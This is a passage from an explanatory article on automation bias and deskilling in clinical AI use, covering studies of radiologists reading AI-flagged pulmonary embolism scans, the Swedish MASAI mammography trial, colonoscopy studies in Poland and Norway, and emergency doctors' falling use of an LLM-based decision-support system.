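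| "I still search the whole image." | The AI has not narrowed her search. | Eye tracking with and without AI, including cases where the AI misses disease |
| "It makes me pause." | She takes longer and uses the time to check. | Decision times when she and the AI agree and disagree, plus a record of which patient data she consults |
| "I agreed because the shadow looked suspicious." | The image, not the AI, caused the decision. | The same image with different AI output, assigned at random |
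| "The explanations help me." | They improve her decisions. | Explanations shown or hidden at random, with accuracy measured separately for right and wrong advice |
| "I can tell when it's wrong." | Her trust falls when the AI errs, and she acts on her doubts. | A trust rating and a decision for each recommendation, compared within the same person before any feedback |
| "I follow it because I'm afraid of being sued." | Legal risk is her motive. | An interview to identify the motive, then an experiment that varies the legal risk |
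| "I think differently now." | Months of AI use have changed how she works. | Unaided tests before she starts using AI and months later, alongside similar clinicians who don't use it |

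## Do the laboratory effects appear in everyday practice?

Hospital records contain some patterns that automation bias could produce. Radiologists at one health system rejected far fewer of an AI's findings after the first year. After doctors in Poland began working with AI, they found fewer growths when they worked without it. Both patterns have other plausible explanations. The strongest evidence from practice comes from a randomised trial of breast screening, which found that AI-supported reading was better overall but didn't measure what radiologists did when the AI was wrong.

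### What differs outside the laboratory

Disease is much rarer in practice than in most experiments, where up to half of the patients may have it. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, note that the vast majority of screening mammograms are negative. A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

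False-negative AI suggestions are rarer still, because the AI can miss a cancer only when there is one. If a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, seven in every 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI misses a fifth of the cancers, the radiologist will see seven false-negative suggestions a year. The experiment with ten NHS readers included 14 in a set of 60 cases.

Deferring to an AI can do less total harm when the AI rarely errs, but clinicians may also check a reliable AI less, as volunteers did in the visual search experiments.

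Mistakes in real cases also have consequences, so a clinician who could miss a fatal clot may check more carefully than a volunteer or a doctor reading test cases. But she may also follow the AI's alarms for fear of a lawsuit. She can also do things that most experiments leave out, such as order another test or ask a colleague.

For research, the most important difference between the laboratory and everyday practice is that in practice the correct diagnosis is often unknown. Experimenters know which scans show disease, but in a hospital, a patient whom the radiologist declares healthy usually goes home without a second scan. The records therefore show whether the radiologist agreed with the AI, but not which of them was right. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's finding may also never hear about the mistake, and so can't learn from it.

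### Five years of pulmonary embolism scans

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 chest CT scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites of a large US health system. Doctors had ordered each scan because they suspected a pulmonary embolism. The sites introduced a commercial AI between August 2019 and July 2022, so nearly half of the scans predate it. The researchers could compare the AI's result with the radiologist's diagnosis for 53,880 of the scans.

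When the AI detected an embolism, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious spot. Otherwise the radiologist saw only a grey indicator. The typical radiologist already had the scan open in 99.7% of cases when the alert arrived, so she often had a chance to look at it first.

Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it reported no embolism and 84% of the time when it flagged one. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. However, a gap like this would appear even if radiologists never looked at the AI's output, because they diagnosed an embolism in only about 10% of scans. If they had chosen those scans at random, they would have agreed with 90% of the AI's negative results and 10% of its positive ones. Actual agreement was 7 percentage points higher than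 this for negative results and 74 points higher for positive ones. Disagreements were also split about evenly, with the AI alone finding an embolism in 1.7% of all scans and the radiologist alone finding one in 1.6%.

Neither figure measures deference, since two accurate readers working separately would also agree most of the time. The change over time is more informative. Radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the AI flagged in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised.

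#### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's flags after years of use, while others accepted almost all of them. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero. The 5% who disagreed most with the AI rejected at least about 65% of its flags at the start, at least 30% by the second year, and at least about 50% by the fifth.

Chance probably accounts for part of this spread. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, about seven each. Since the AI flagged about one scan in ten, many of them probably saw one flag or none. A radiologist who sees two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%, which is weak evidence of her attitude to AI.

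Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0% (p = 0.037). Neither experience nor the number of scans read was clearly related to how often they agreed with the flags. Radiologists rejected slightly fewer flags at night (15.4%) than during the day (18.5%), as expected if tired people defer more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

#### Hovering over the alert

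The software also recorded whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alert before signing the report. The researchers divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Share of alerts the radiologists hovered over | Agreement when the AI flagged an embolism |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

Agreement with the AI was highest among radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely hover may disagree because they bypass the AI and rely on their own reading, while those who hover often may examine its evidence and find reasons to reject it.

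The explanation fits the pattern, but the disagreement could also cause the hovering. A radiologist who sees no clot where the AI reports one has good reason to hover over the alert to see what it marked, so those who disagree often would also hover often. Because the figures are averages for each radiologist, they don't show whether radiologists hovered on the scans where they disagreed with the AI. The software also logged every hover as lasting exactly one minute, so a glance can't be told from a careful look. Each group had only 38 or 39 radiologists, and the differences between the groups were modestly significant (p = 0.029).

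### Learning or growing deference?

Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned that the AI was usually right, or because they stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both possibilities and add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and liability.

The rejection rate can't distinguish these explanations, as an invented example shows. Suppose 90 of every 100 flags are correct and ten are false.

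| | First year | Second year, if radiologists learned | Second year, if they deferred more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags rejected (of 90) | 21 | 3 | 8 |
| False flags rejected (of 10) | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| All flags rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |

Radiologists who learned to tell correct flags from false ones would accept more of the correct flags and still catch nearly all of the false ones, while radiologists who deferred more would accept more of both. In this example, deference might still leave patients as a group better off, because radiologists would accept 13 more correct flags and only five more false ones. But the patients with those five false flags could receive blood-thinning drugs for a clot they don't have.

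To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know which flags were correct. A panel of specialists could reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original report. If the radiologists had learned, their acceptance of false flags should not have risen.

Researchers could also measure how often radiologists agree with the AI when they can't see its output. They could run the software on the 54,150 scans from before its introduction and compare its results with the radiologists' original diagnoses, or a hospital could hide the output on a random share of new scans. If agreement rose over the years only where radiologists saw the output, changes in the patients or the software would be unlikely to explain the rise.

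Such changes are a real possibility, because the vendor improved the interface during the study, sites joined at different times, and some of the radiologists changed from year to year. The number of diagnoses is also puzzling. The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans, so accepting an additional 18% of its flags should have raised the share of scans with a diagnosed embolism by nearly two percentage points, other things being equal. The researchers saw no discernible change in that share, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could easily hide a rise of that size.

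The scans that the AI called negative give little sign of growing complacency. If radiologists had gradually stopped searching them, they should have found fewer of the embolisms that the AI missed over time. On average, they diagnosed an embolism in 2–3% of these scans throughout. This doesn't rule out complacency that began as soon as the AI was introduced.

#### What follow-up scans can show

Second scans give little evidence of who was right when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had one within 30 days. The published percentages imply that about 48 of these patients had an embolism that only the radiologist had diagnosed, and about 26 had one that only the AI had flagged.

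In the first group, neither the radiologist nor the AI found an embolism on 54% of second scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. In the second group, both found an embolism in about eight of the 26 patients. The radiologist may have been wrong to reject the first flag, or a new clot could have formed. Patients who return for another scan are also likely to have persistent symptoms, so they don't represent patients who weren't scanned again.

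The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the AI to 5.1% afterwards, a difference of about five standard errors. One-year mortality barely changed. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so comparing the two periods can't show whether the AI helped or harmed patients.

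### More cancers found in Swedish screening

Random assignment avoids many of these problems. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious findings for them.

In a trial of mammography screening, AI-supported reading found more cancers than reading without AI (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) and reduced the number of readings by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the rates of interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the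 two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial showed that AI did not make interval cancers substantially more common, but it did not show that AI made them rarer.

Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures work out to roughly 75 more cancers found with AI-supported reading, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterward, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Earlier detection may still help those women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. According to Sánchez, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

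#### How automation bias can exist within a net benefit

A radiologist can miss a cancer because the AI did not mark it, even if she finds more cancers overall with its help. The table shows how this might happen with 100 cancers. The numbers are invented, but the totals are close to the sensitivities in the trial.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85 cancers that the AI marks | 66 | 77 |
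| 15 cancers that the AI misses | 8 | 4 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 81 |

In this example, radiologists miss half of the cancers that the AI didn't mark but that they would have found on their own, a loss about as severe as the one in the NHS experiment. Sensitivity still rises by seven points because the AI marks most of the cancers. The trial's result is equally compatible with this pattern and with no automation bias.

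Specificity can hide commission errors in the same way. It could stay at 98.5% if the AI's marks led radiologists to recall some healthy women but its low scores kept them from recalling others.

The trial also tested a way of organising screening rather than the effect of AI marks on a radiologist. Many women in the AI group had their images read by one radiologist instead of two. If that radiologist missed a cancer the AI had not marked, the reason may have been deference to the AI or the lack of a second reader who might have caught it.

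The researchers could look for automation bias by running the AI on the standard group's mammograms afterwards. This would identify the cancers the AI would have missed and show how many of them the radiologists had found without it. If, among women who still had two readers, the radiologists in the AI group found a much smaller share of the cancers the AI missed, deference would be a likely explanation.

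In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and radiologists with moderate to high experience. Less experienced readers might defer to AI more, as they did in several of the experiments.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

AI could also affect how clinicians work when they aren't using it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around any possible adenoma.

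In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, according to a summary by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

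The doctors had no AI output to defer to, so this isn't automation bias in the strict sense. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, which occurs in a single judgement, from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians gradually practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They argue that skill reallocation is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

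Romańczyk suggests in WBHM's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* that doctors are "subconsciously waiting for the green box" and paying less attention, which would be closer to a habit than a lost skill.

#### Objections to the Polish study

Johan Hulleman, who studies people's reliance on AI at Manchester University, told the same outlet that three months seemed very short for losing a skill that had taken 26 years to build. He thought differences between the patients, such as their average age, might explain the drop. He noted that nobody knows how many growths the patients really had.

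In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. For a change in age to explain the whole drop, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall from, say, half before the AI arrived to about a quarter afterwards. In a statistical model that included age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI.

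However, the study did not assign colonoscopies to AI at random, so the patients examined without it in the later period may have differed from earlier patients in other ways. If clinics tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would have fallen even if the doctors worked as before.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or rushed. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Like Hulleman, he doubted that doctors could lose a skill in three months, but he thought they might have changed their habits.

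Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori replied to several published letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials should now test whether the effect is real. They added that if working with AI makes doctors perform worse without it, trials in which the same doctors use AI for some patients and not for others will overestimate its benefit.

#### A Norwegian trial that found no decline

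Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The team measured how often they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. (Polyps are growths in the bowel, and adenomas are one type.)

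| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval excludes a fall as large as the 31% drop in odds in Poland.

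Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of performance may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Because the trial counted only larger polyps, it could have missed a decline in the detection of small ones.

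The trial provides weaker evidence about inexperienced doctors. They reached the last phase an average of 24 months after their first colonoscopy in the study, and may have improved enough with practice to hide any loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also cite a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Its design was closer to that of the Polish study, but it lasted three years, which again gave doctors time to improve. These studies make a large and lasting loss of skill seem unlikely, but they don't rule out a short-lived lapse in attention.

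AI may improve colonoscopy less in practice than in trials. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that real-world studies have found smaller gains in adenoma detection, and that doctors may trust the AI too much or distrust it after seeing its errors.

### AI use during emergency shifts

Clinicians can also stop consulting an AI, which most laboratory experiments rule out by putting its answer on the screen. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study that followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two units of an emergency department. Doctors in one unit could open SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

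Doctors' use of the system nonetheless fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each hour of a shift (confidence interval 17% to 38%). If that rate held, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening the system at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance eight hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline during shifts to fatigue, but the number of waiting patients and the kinds of decisions also change as a shift goes on. Doctors were more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, so they seem to have saved it for cases where they expected it to help. The decline over four weeks might be due more to the novelty wearing off.

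In the tumour-cell experiment, pathologists relied on the AI slightly more when they were hurried. The emergency doctors did the opposite, perhaps because consulting their AI took extra effort, whereas the pathologists could save effort by accepting a number already in front of them. Fatigue could therefore make doctors defer more to a prompt on a scan but make less use of a tool they have to open. The usage figures don't show how carefully the emergency doctors checked the advice when they opened the system late in a shift.
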